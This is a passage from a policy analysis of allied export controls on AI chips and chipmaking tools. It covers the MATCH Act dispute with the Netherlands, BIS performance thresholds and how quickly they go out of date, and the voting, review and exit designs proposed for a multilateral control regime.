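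An ally gains less by dropping a control if the United States must then restore its own limits on the ally's firms. Suppose the ally could gain sales worth 10 units a year by dropping the control. If US officials took four months to notice and two more to restore the limits, the ally would gain 5 units in total. If the US limits did not return, it would gain 50 units over five years. This comparison assumes that Washington enforces its limits and that the ally's firms obey them.

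Servicing may matter more than new sales in the short run, because chipmakers rely on toolmakers to keep their machines running. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can do so even when their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine. Negotiators have softened the act's servicing provision so that allied companies would need US permission to maintain restricted machines. A later administration could therefore approve most applications without changing the statute.

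### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that Chinese companies have bought from allies what they could no longer buy from American firms. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, calls this the "allied gap" in controls on chipmaking equipment. *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) gives the example of SMIC, which relies on ASML immersion machines to make fairly advanced chips. No Chinese manufacturer has proved that it can supply an equivalent machine in volume.

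When export controls apply to a particular plant, a company can order a machine for an old production line and later move it to a better one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes a bill that would try to prevent this by applying controls to companies and their affiliates instead. This is a sound answer to a known weakness, although it would also catch machines used to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

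The remaining argument is about competition. Applied Materials and other American firms have lost Chinese business that Dutch and Japanese rivals can still take, so allied governments can reasonably see a commercial motive here. The House text bars officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm US companies' technology leadership relative to allied ones. The security case doesn't depend on that clause, but the clause makes it harder to persuade the Dutch government.

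Supporters were still pressing for the bill in the autumn. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in August, after the Senate had put the bill into its defence package. Three Republican committee chairmen made a similar call on 12 November.

### What the allies and China object to

The Dutch government mainly objects to the US deciding what ASML may sell to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the MATCH Act's reach over those sales was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds the economic risk to ASML and a Dutch preference for judging licences case by case. China provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, but that share has already fallen by about a third.

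Dutch ministers took their campaign against the MATCH Act abroad. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, quotes foreign minister Tom Berendsen telling reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". Saying this in Beijing probably did not help his case in Congress. Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" beside French president Emmanuel Macron, and Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Five other EU governments had already sided with the Dutch.

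Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing tools. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible, since a Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML has more reason to test an inferior local machine. It is hard to tell how much one more restriction would matter, because Beijing has already funded such substitutes for years.

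The allies can also point to a double standard. Washington approved large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while pressing the Netherlands to stop selling machines that can make much weaker chips. A defender could answer that an exported chip provides a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine can produce new chips for many years, so a government could sell chips and withhold machines to keep China dependent. But American companies would then keep their Chinese customers while Dutch ones lost theirs, which is what the allies object to. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in the same defence package, would weaken that objection by limiting Nvidia as well.

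Japan has a similar commercial stake, and its politicians reasonably feared Chinese retaliation in 2023. According to CSIS, as the Dutch moved closer to US policy, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, warned of consequences and said, "China won't just swallow this". In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers soon ran short of parts. China's government objects that the US approach coerces third countries, but it has shown that it can pressure them too.

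### Does pressure make controls last?

No supplier state's chip controls are purely voluntary. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted controls in 2023 after months of American lobbying. Neither has since ended a major one, so there is no abandoned major control to compare with those that lasted. Their record is therefore better evidence of why allies adopt controls than of why they keep them.

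The case of ASML's older machines is the most informative. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over shipments of the 1970i and 1980i to certain advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch rule of September 2024 moved that licensing to the Dutch government, and ASML said it would now apply there instead of to the American government. The Netherlands accepted a tighter control and regained the licensing decisions. The rule has lasted more than two years and through a change of government, probably in part because Dutch officials run it themselves.

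Earlier American pressure on allies had mixed results. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain and France ordered firms to carry out their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. In 1987 Washington learned that Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress demanded sanctions on Toshiba, and Japan responded with heavier penalties and more licensing staff, reforms that remained after the dispute ended.

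Pressure seems to last when it makes a government enforce something it broadly agrees with. Japan already accepted the rule that Toshiba had broken, while the Europeans thought the pipeline was good for them. The MATCH Act would test both kinds of pressure. The Dutch already restrict advanced lithography, so a demand to cover a few more machines might resemble the 2024 episode. A demand to stop selling to ordinary Chinese factories, or to get American permission before repairing a Dutch machine, looks more like the pipeline dispute.

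Firms may comply with US controls even if their governments reject them. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply, yet large ones such as Total left Iran anyway because they could not risk their American business. ASML depends on American components and customers, so it would probably obey a US rule that the Dutch government rejected. Such compliance would last only as long as the United States enforced the rule.

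Relying on the threat of US action would tie all the allied controls to one government. Suppose four allies keep their controls by choice, and each independently has a 98% chance of keeping them in any period. All four controls last four periods 72% of the time, and the chance that all four end in that time is about 1 in 28,000. Now suppose the allies comply only out of fear of US action, and the threat has a 90% chance of staying credible in each period. The threat lasts four periods 66% of the time. In the remaining third or so of cases, all four allies are free to drop their controls together. Given how often US chip policy has changed since January 2025, 90% may be too high.

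A statute would make the threat steadier. ChinaTalk argues that the act would make the American controls almost impossible to change, because a president could no longer reverse them alone. The House version would be less durable, since its five-year limit would end the duty to act against allies in December 2031 if the bill became law this month. Officials could probably keep the US rules after that under the Export Control Reform Act, but they could also drop them.

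The Senate sponsors seem to prefer consent. Their text calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and mentions positive incentives. If the Netherlands and Japan did write matching rules in 2027, those rules would have no end date unless their governments added one, and they could outlive the law that forced them. That would depend on which ministers were in office in The Hague and Tokyo when the pressure stopped, and on whether those ministers saw the rules as their own.

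## How long does a limit on chips or chipmaking tools stay useful?

Even if all five supplier states keep their licence requirements, a control fails once its technical limit no longer covers the hardware that officials wanted to stop. Chip designers can cause this within weeks by cutting only the feature that the rule measures. Chipmaking tools change more slowly, and limits on them lose their effect for other reasons.

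### What the US limit measures

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance, which it defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can do at its theoretical peak. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations take up most of an AI model's computing time. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to make the results comparable. Counting multiplications and additions separately, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a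 chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the higher figure counts.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a rate the chip reaches only when it can skip many zeros. BIS counts the rate without this shortcut, which is half as high, so the H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has larger and faster memory but the same processor, so its TPP is the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of either chip, which matches this calculation.

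BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. BIS added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit with many smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but would still need a licence because its density would be about 19. A tenth of an H100 would escape the density test, which starts at a TPP of 1,600, but a buyer would need ten to replace one H100 and would lose speed moving data between them.

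### From the A800 to the H20

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it had the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions. By early November Nvidia had a replacement for China, the A800. The Express Tribune reported that it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Its processor was as fast as the A100's. Nvidia then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s were shipped to China.

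In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, as National Law Review explains, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added lower limits that take density into account. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) read this as a signal to chip designers not to bother developing powerful chips for China, because later rules would restrict those too. Nvidia still developed the H20 for the Chinese market.

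| Chip | TPP | What Nvidia cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Nothing | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Data exchange between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Nothing | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Data exchange between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 85% of the H100's processing | Legal until April 2025 |

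For data-centre chips, the lower limits began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so neither limit covered it. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100 had. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters greatly when a company runs a trained model because the processor has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

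This gap in the measure may be growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, it defined the affected chips by memory and data-exchange speed instead of TPP.

The 2022 limit lasted about a year before officials had to change it, and the 2023 limit lasted about a year and a half. Nvidia took only a month after the 2022 limit to produce the A800.

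### The conditions for the H200

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Both limits are close to the specifications of existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. Nvidia's B200, from its later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so its export still faces a presumption of denial.

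The rule also makes it difficult for Nvidia to sell another chip made only for China, like the H20. It caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of US shipments of the same chip, so a chip with no US shipments would have a quota of zero. BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, although the conditions do not include this restriction.

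Besides the independent laboratory test, the rule sets conditions on who uses the chips:

- The exporter lists remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- A cloud provider that buys the chips may not pass models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- The buyer describes its physical security and how it screens customers.

The laboratory test, which covers a sample from each shipment, is the easiest condition to enforce because it takes place in the United States. Enforcing the conditions on users depends on what Chinese buyers report. Khawam cites two analysts at the Center for a New American Security who concluded that verification would be hard because buyers could redirect chips once in China. Officials may also have had little time to check. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing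 three people, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Beijing held back more chips than these conditions did. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

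### How far a fixed limit falls behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that the speed of AI hardware on 16-bit numbers has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its earlier estimate for raw operations, which excluded gains from specialised circuits and shorter number formats, was about 20% a year. Nvidia's best data-centre chips have improved faster, with total processing performance (TPP) rising about 55% a year from the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in late 2024.

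The table shows a limit of 4,800 TPP as a share of the leading chip's TPP, assuming BIS had kept that limit from October 2022, when the H100 was the leading chip.

| Growth of leading chips | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 30% | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| 36% a year | 30% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| 55% a year | 30% | 13% | 5% | 2% |

A fixed limit gets stricter as the frontier advances. A Chinese company that can buy only chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 falls further behind an American one every year, unless designers improve those chips in ways the limit doesn't measure. But over time the limit also starts to cover ordinary products.

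The limit covered gaming cards as soon as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange condition. The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300 and was on Nvidia's list of affected products, which The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reproduces. BIS had foreseen the problem. It exempted chips not meant for data centres if their TPP was under 4,800, and it let exporters of stronger ones notify it and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence. Nvidia also made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

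Gaming cards have improved more slowly than data-centre chips. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is only about 27% above the 4090, a gain of 11% a year. The next card down, the RTX 5080, is at about 3,600. At the same rate of improvement, its successor would pass the 2022 limit of 4,800 in late 2027. The limit would therefore catch the best gaming card at once and the second best after about five years. Officials can probably accept that for a while, since few people buy such cards and the exemption covers the rest.

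Limits on whole data centres become outdated in the same way. The November 2026 rule on remote access, as Legal 500 describes it, applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. If leading chips keep improving by 36% a year from the B200's level, it will equal about 50 leading chips after six years, few enough to fit in a small server room.

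### Ways to move a limit

Allies can agree on new values together, but the process is slow. BIS (2022) said in a briefing that it intended to propose its October 2022 values to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. Before that year's plenary, the United States dropped the data-exchange condition because Nvidia had designed around it. If the members had adopted the original values, they would have copied the loophole into dozens of national lists. An item can take 20 to 27 months to pass through Wassenaar and into national law. In that time, the leading chip, improving 36% a year, becomes 1.7 to 2 times as powerful.

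Updates are faster when officials can change the numbers on their own authority, but BIS still took a year to deal with the A800. It spent part of that year consulting technical advisers and reviewing 43 public comments on 78 topics. One commenter asked for longer notice before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

The United States has tried slowing down delegated updates, with poor results. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS, an older measure of speed, to a group of countries that included China and Russia. The president could raise the limit only after giving Congress 180 days' notice. By 1999 desktop computers such as Apple's Power Mac G4 had reached it. Congress later cut the notice to 60 days, and by early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. Processors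 had not improved nearly that much, but officials had partly given up on the control because buyers could link ordinary machines into a cluster that did the work of a controlled one.

The AI OVERWATCH Act risks repeating this by locking its thresholds. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* summarises the December 2025 version, in which the lock would last until 18 months after the administration submitted its strategy. A policy committee could then change the limits by majority vote. If leading chips became 36% more powerful each year, they would be almost 60% more powerful by the end of those 18 months.

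An indexed limit would move by formula, for example by staying at a fixed share of the best chip on sale. Wassenaar's limit on computers has come close to this without a formula, rising through a series of agreements from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 in 2021, or about 35% a year. In a rule updating these older computer limits, BIS (2023) cited a widespread belief that single processors would reach up to 2 weighted teraflops.

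The Bureau of Industry and Security has also written future increases in a transistor limit into a rule. Its January 2025 rule for foundries exempts some chips without high-bandwidth memory from the presumption that they are controlled AI processors. To qualify, a chip must have fewer than 35 billion transistors if exported in 2027, and fewer than 40 billion if exported in 2029 or later. The text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by oversight. A schedule like this lets companies plan, but the increase of about 7% a year was a guess, and officials may have to correct it.

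Whether to index a limit depends on its purpose. In 2023 BIS wanted to keep China from training AI models with uses in advanced warfare, and chips that were good enough for this in 2023 will still be good enough in 2028. Its 2026 rule aims partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Indexing serves that aim but defeats the earlier one. If BIS had indexed the 21,000 limit at 36% a year, the limit would reach about 38,800 by January 2028, and the B200 would qualify.

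Better algorithms make it even harder to keep a particular AI capability out of reach. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve AI without more computing power, so hardware limits become less effective. Suppose a given model needed half as much computation each year. To keep that model equally hard to train, officials would have to cut a performance limit of 4,800 to 300 after four years. The AI processor in Apple's M4, a chip for tablets and laptops, already reaches about that level. No government would require licences for those devices, so a limit on chips can delay a capability but not prevent it permanently. The argument is weaker against a limit meant to preserve a lead, because American companies can use better algorithms too.

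Officials could also set an end date for the numerical threshold while keeping the licence requirement. If every data-centre processor needed a licence once the threshold lapsed, chipmakers would press officials to publish a new one on time, but if none did, chipmakers would have reason to delay it. The October 2023 rule had a dated provision of this kind, a temporary permission for some exports that ended at the start of 2026, when the normal licence requirement applied again. With a strict fallback, officials might miss the date and block sales of chips that nobody worries about.

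### Why tool limits last longer

A limit on lithography machines does not have to keep pace with a product that improves every year. The entry for EUV machines has needed little change, and immersion DUV machines have used the same wavelength of light for about two decades. The limit on DUV machines has changed to cover older equipment. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the US controls to more types of tool. The controls already covered immersion machines that align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres, and the rule added some that manage only 2.4. Chinese factories had learned to make chips with finer features on such machines by exposing the same layer several times.

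Tools also last longer than chips. A data centre may replace its AI chips after about five years, while a lithography machine can work for decades with maintenance. A late control on tools therefore leaves a large stock of working machines in place. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, so they added at least 170 after the Dutch controls on the best models began. The estimate does not separate immersion machines, which matter most for advanced chips, from simpler ones.

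The controls have had more effect on what these machines can make. Industry insiders told the newspaper that only about 40% of the advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, a factory needs twice as many wafers, and roughly twice as much machine time, for each good chip. David Dai of the broker Bernstein said Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

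China has room to make more chips of the kind it makes now. Raising the yield from 40% to 60% would increase output as much as buying 50% more machines, without needing an export licence. The tool limits still seem to restrict how advanced China's chips are, but they do much less to restrict how many it makes.

### Do controls speed up substitution or delay it?

Local firms made less than 10% of chipmaking-tool sales in China in 2021 and more than 25% in 2026, according to Bernstein estimates reported in Hindustan Times. If the share kept rising by about three percentage points a year, it would reach half in about eight years. The controls and Beijing's older subsidies probably both contributed, and nobody can observe how fast the share would have grown without the controls. The share also covers all types of tools, and Chinese firms have done best in etching and cleaning, not in lithography.

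In a collection of comments that includes Cytera and Rostoum, Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that controls are ineffective in the medium term and counterproductive in the long run, because the target country learns to do without the restricted technology. His example is Huawei, which developed a coding method for 5G networks by hiring academics and spending heavily. This is a weak parallel for lithography, because a coding method is mathematics, while an immersion lithography machine needs lenses, lasers and thousands of other parts that few firms can make. In the same collection, his colleague Matthew Eitel notes that problems with Huawei's chips forced DeepSeek to delay a model, so the substitutes were still slowing Chinese developers.

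There is other evidence of delay. Khawam reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at no more than 20%, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. Chatham House, though sceptical of controls, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Its main counterexample, DeepSeek, is weaker evidence against controls than it seems, because the company reportedly trained its R1 model on H800s, chips that the limit at the time did not cover.

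Selling to China may not prevent substitution either. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor industry leader whom Khawam quotes, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Beijing has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. If Beijing intends to replace foreign suppliers regardless of allied policy, a ban costs the allies less in the long run than Cytera suggests, though they still lose sales that help pay for their research.

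Export controls can hold China back and speed up its development of substitutes at the same time. Suppose Chinese toolmakers would take 15 years to match a foreign machine if Chinese chip factories could keep buying it, and 10 years under a ban. With the ban, China would become independent five years sooner, but its factories would go ten years without new machines of that quality. After that the ban would achieve nothing, and the foreign toolmakers would have lost the Chinese market. Ten years without new machines could matter a great deal for EUV, which China has never been allowed to buy. It would matter less for DUV, because Chinese factories could keep using the hundreds of machines they already have.

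## Which design suits restrictions on advanced compute?

If allies want their controls on fast-changing chips and slow-changing tools to last, they have to decide what happens when they fail to agree, who may change the technical values, and how a government can leave the arrangement. Most of the possible answers fall into five designs.

- Design A has a fixed term and continues only if every member votes to renew it, like the EU's sanctions on Russia.
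- Design B also has a fixed term, but a qualified majority can renew it.
- Design C has no end date, and members can remove or amend it only by unanimity, as with most of the Wassenaar list.
- Design D consists of parallel national rules without a common text, which is roughly how the chip controls work now.
- Design E is a common baseline among the supplier states with no end date. It has a review clause with a fixed date, delegated updates of thresholds and a duty to give notice before leaving.

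Designs A, C and D have long records. No group of supplier states has run an export control under B or E, so judgements about those two are inferred from institutions that use some of their parts. The comparison assumes that design E has a review every two years, yearly updates by officials, 12 months' notice, and a rule that four of the five states can end the baseline.

### How the designs compare

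| Design | Survives one hostile government | Can be agreed | Stays technically current | Ends when its purpose is gone | Works through national licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed term, unanimous renewal | No, if that government refuses every concession | Fairly likely, because the end date limits each state's risk | Partly; members can revise it at renewal, but one can block | Yes, by default | Yes, though national rules may outlast the agreement |
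| B: fixed term, majority renewal | On paper | Unlikely | Yes, at each renewal | Yes, once its majority is gone | Weakly; an outvoted government still grants licences |
| C: open-ended, unanimous removal | On paper | Hard, because joining looks permanent | No | No; one state can prolong it | Weakly, for the same reason as B |
| D: parallel national rules | Partly; the other four keep theirs | Yes; it already exists | Unevenly | Sometimes; any state can repeal, but few bother | Yes |
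| E: open-ended baseline with review, updates and notice | Partly; the other four keep theirs and get a warning | Possibly | Yes, if officials have the staff and powers | Only if the review has consequences | Yes, if it also covers licensing policy |

Design A is the only one that lets a single government end the control for everyone. The EU has avoided this by making concessions, but those work only on a government that wants something else more than it wants to end the control. Designs B and C keep the common text in force even if one member objects, but that member's own officials still decide which licences to grant.

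Design B would be the hardest to agree on, because each member would have to accept being outvoted on security policy. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." He was objecting to the MATCH Act, and a vote among allies would be fairer than an American statute. But the other four states could still outvote the Netherlands on a machine that only a Dutch company makes, and a Dutch government seems unlikely to accept that.

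Taiwan's status would also complicate a formal treaty under any of the designs, since none of the other four supplier states has diplomatic relations with Taipei. An informal text avoids this problem, and COCOM lasted 45 years without a treaty.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot on their own control items outside the Wassenaar list, and that joining a small regime for DUV machines would take slow and difficult legislation. The first claim is too strong, since both governments controlled unlisted tools in 2023 and the Dutch added more overnight in 2024. The claim about legislation is more convincing for restrictions on named buyers or on what citizens may do, where allied law offers fewer tools.

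### One hostile government over six years

In this illustrative scenario, five supplier states adopt a common control at the start of year one. It covers chipmaking tools and any chip with more than 30% of the leading chip's performance, roughly the ratio the United States chose in October 2022. Leading chips double in performance every two years. At the start of year two, one state gets a government that wants to end the control, refuses every concession and stays in office through year six. The other four keep supporting the control. Terms under designs A and B last two years, and members reset the chip limit at each renewal.

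The last column counts one state applying the control for one year as a state-year, so the most possible is 30.

| Design | In force at the end of year six | Chip limit as a share of the leading chip | State-years of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing; the control ended after year two | None | 10 |
| B | All five states' controls | 15% | 30 |
| C | All five states' controls | 4% | 30 |
| D | Four states' controls | 4% to 21%, depending on each state's updates | 25 |
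| E | Four states' controls | 21% | 26 |

The figures assume that the hostile government follows any common rule that binds it. If it approves nearly every licence application from the start of year two, B, C, D and E all end with four working controls and 25 state-years. Designs B and C do best only if a government that opposes the control keeps refusing licences for four or five years, which Britain's behaviour in 1957 suggests it would not do.

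Design E beats D by only one state-year, the year of notice, but it also has a common, fairly recent chip limit. Under C the hostile government can block every update, so the limit falls from 30% of the leading chip to about 4%. If gaming cards that started at 60% of the limit improved by 11% a year, they would need a licence by year six. An outdated limit matters less if the allies want to deny a fixed amount of computing power than if they want to keep a lead.

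The assumption that the other four stay is optimistic. After Britain abandoned the China differential, most COCOM members followed within months, even though they shared a common text. Counting state-years also weights all states equally, although some exits, such as a Dutch one, would matter more than others.

The American government could also be the one that turns against the controls. Without American pressure, the other four would probably loosen theirs too, whichever design they had signed.

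If the hostile government instead lost an election at the end of year five, its successor could start refusing licences the next day under B or C, because the common rule would still exist. Under D or E it would have to adopt the control again, and under A all five governments would need a new agreement. Design E could narrow this gap by letting a former member return just by notifying the others.

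### What a notice period can do

The Paris climate agreement shows that a notice period protects an agreement best when it lasts past the next election. A country cannot give notice in its first three years as a member, and its exit takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020. The Biden administration rejoined on 19 February 2021, 107 days later. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, only the one-year wait applied, and the United States was out again by the end of January 2026, with three years of his term left.

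A shorter period can still give time to negotiate. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to give. An export control agreement should therefore require a country that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

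Requiring notice before withdrawal makes states less likely to join. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of turning against a six-year control at the start of year two. It would apply the control for 4.5 years on average without a notice clause and 4.8 years with 12 months' notice. Judged by average duration alone, the clause is worth having only if the state is at least 94% as likely to join with it as without it. With 24 months' notice, the average rises to 5.1 years and the threshold falls to 88%. This calculation leaves out the time notice gives allies to prepare, for example by restricting components or offering compensation. That time may be worth more than the extra months of control.

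A notice period should apply only when a government loosens controls, because a delay before tightening gives buyers time to stockpile. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. While a government is withdrawing from the controls, its licence requirement stays in force, so buyers can place orders but cannot take delivery.

Enforcing a notice clause would be difficult. A Dutch minister can repeal the lithography regulation as quickly as a predecessor extended it, and a political promise of notice would not prevent that. Each country could legislate that a repeal takes effect 12 months after publication, though a determined government could repeal that provision first. The main penalty available today is for BIS to withdraw the licence exceptions it gives to countries with matching controls, which it could do as long as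 the American government still cared about the controls.

### Making a review matter

The Security Council's 60-day reviews of the ban on sales to Iraq had little effect because the results had no consequences. A useful review clause needs a consequence milder than letting the controls lapse. For example, if officials missed a review deadline, licensing policy could move from presumed denial to case-by-case review until they published their reasons. Exporters would still need licences, but ministries that wanted a strict policy would have to defend it. The five supplier states should let any four of them adopt the review, because otherwise one hostile member could block it and trigger the relaxation.

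The review also needs a question that officials can answer. The U.S. House text of the MATCH Act requires American agencies to review every year for five years which tools and factories warrant controls. They must also work out how to determine that no country of concern makes high volumes of a tool with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This is a good test for a tool control, because a ban achieves little once China makes an equivalent machine.

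Chips have no equally clear test, because their value depends on how many a buyer has and how well it uses them. Officials would have to judge whether the gap in computing power still existed and still served ministers' aims. That makes it easier for a review to simply confirm the current policy.

### What published proposals leave open

Most proposals for an allied regime describe who should join and what it should cover, but give much less detail about its duration, voting rules or exit terms.

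In May 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former US licensing official, and Emily Weinstein, a policy researcher, proposed a regime of "techno-democracies". Members would give themselves legal powers to control items that the existing regimes leave out, and would align their licensing policies. In return, most US extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. Wolf and Weinstein feared that cooperation against Russia would fade unless governments wrote it into law, so they evidently meant the regime to last. They blamed the consensus rule for giving Russia a veto in the older regimes, but did not say how the new one would vote or how a member could leave. If it decided by consensus among friends, it would be design C. China-US Focus, a website published by a Hong Kong foundation, questions whether a COCOM-style regime against China is feasible. The doubt is fair, since COCOM's members traded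 far less with the Soviet bloc than the supplier states do with China.

CSIS proposals differ on membership. In 2022 CSIS recommended a coalition broader than Wassenaar, whose members would share a control list and tell one another about exports in advance. It did not propose a term, a voting rule or an exit procedure, though it noted that companies wanted a regime that allowed long-term planning. CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* argues instead that a smaller, more focused group is more likely to reach consensus, and that members will need benefits outside export controls, such as intelligence cooperation. Benson and Mouradian, in *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, found no clear best choice among five options, but recommended a body that would also cover investment screening, supply chains and industrial strategy.

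A wider remit, like the EU's, gives members more to bargain with but also more matters on which to hold up a vote. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, takes the idea furthest by proposing free trade among leading democracies, with a joint export-control regime as one of the duties of membership. A government that left the regime would risk losing access to the whole market, which would deter withdrawal much more than a notice clause. But negotiating such a bloc would take far longer than matching a few chip thresholds.

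André Brunel, a technology lawyer, gives the most specific answer on voting. Writing in C4ISRNET, a defence publication, he called for a treaty among the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan that would let each member veto the others' exports. This would revive COCOM's general exceptions, with refusal as the default. If each of the other five members independently approved 90% of applications, about 40% would be vetoed. Washington would gain a say over ASML's machines and The Hague over Nvidia's chips, so neither government would easily accept the treaty. Brunel acknowledges that it would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, but he doesn't say how long it would last or how a member could withdraw.

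Proposals to govern AI through computing power have similar gaps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same five supplier states would sell advanced chips only to countries that met international safeguards on AI development. A country that later complied could ask them to reassess, so there is a stated condition for ending the denial. But Belfield's outline does not include a term or a withdrawal procedure, or say how the five would decide that a country had complied. If the decision had to be unanimous, one state could stop a compliant country from buying the chips indefinitely.

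On thresholds, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to design E. It proposes that an expert panel regularly revise limits on AI training and that regulators have the power to act quickly on the panel's advice. The suggested trigger is a model that reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. This trigger would suit a limit meant to deny a capability but would do little for one meant to preserve a lead.

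### The case against durable controls

Critics have good reasons to distrust controls that last by default, and design E addresses some of their objections much better than others.

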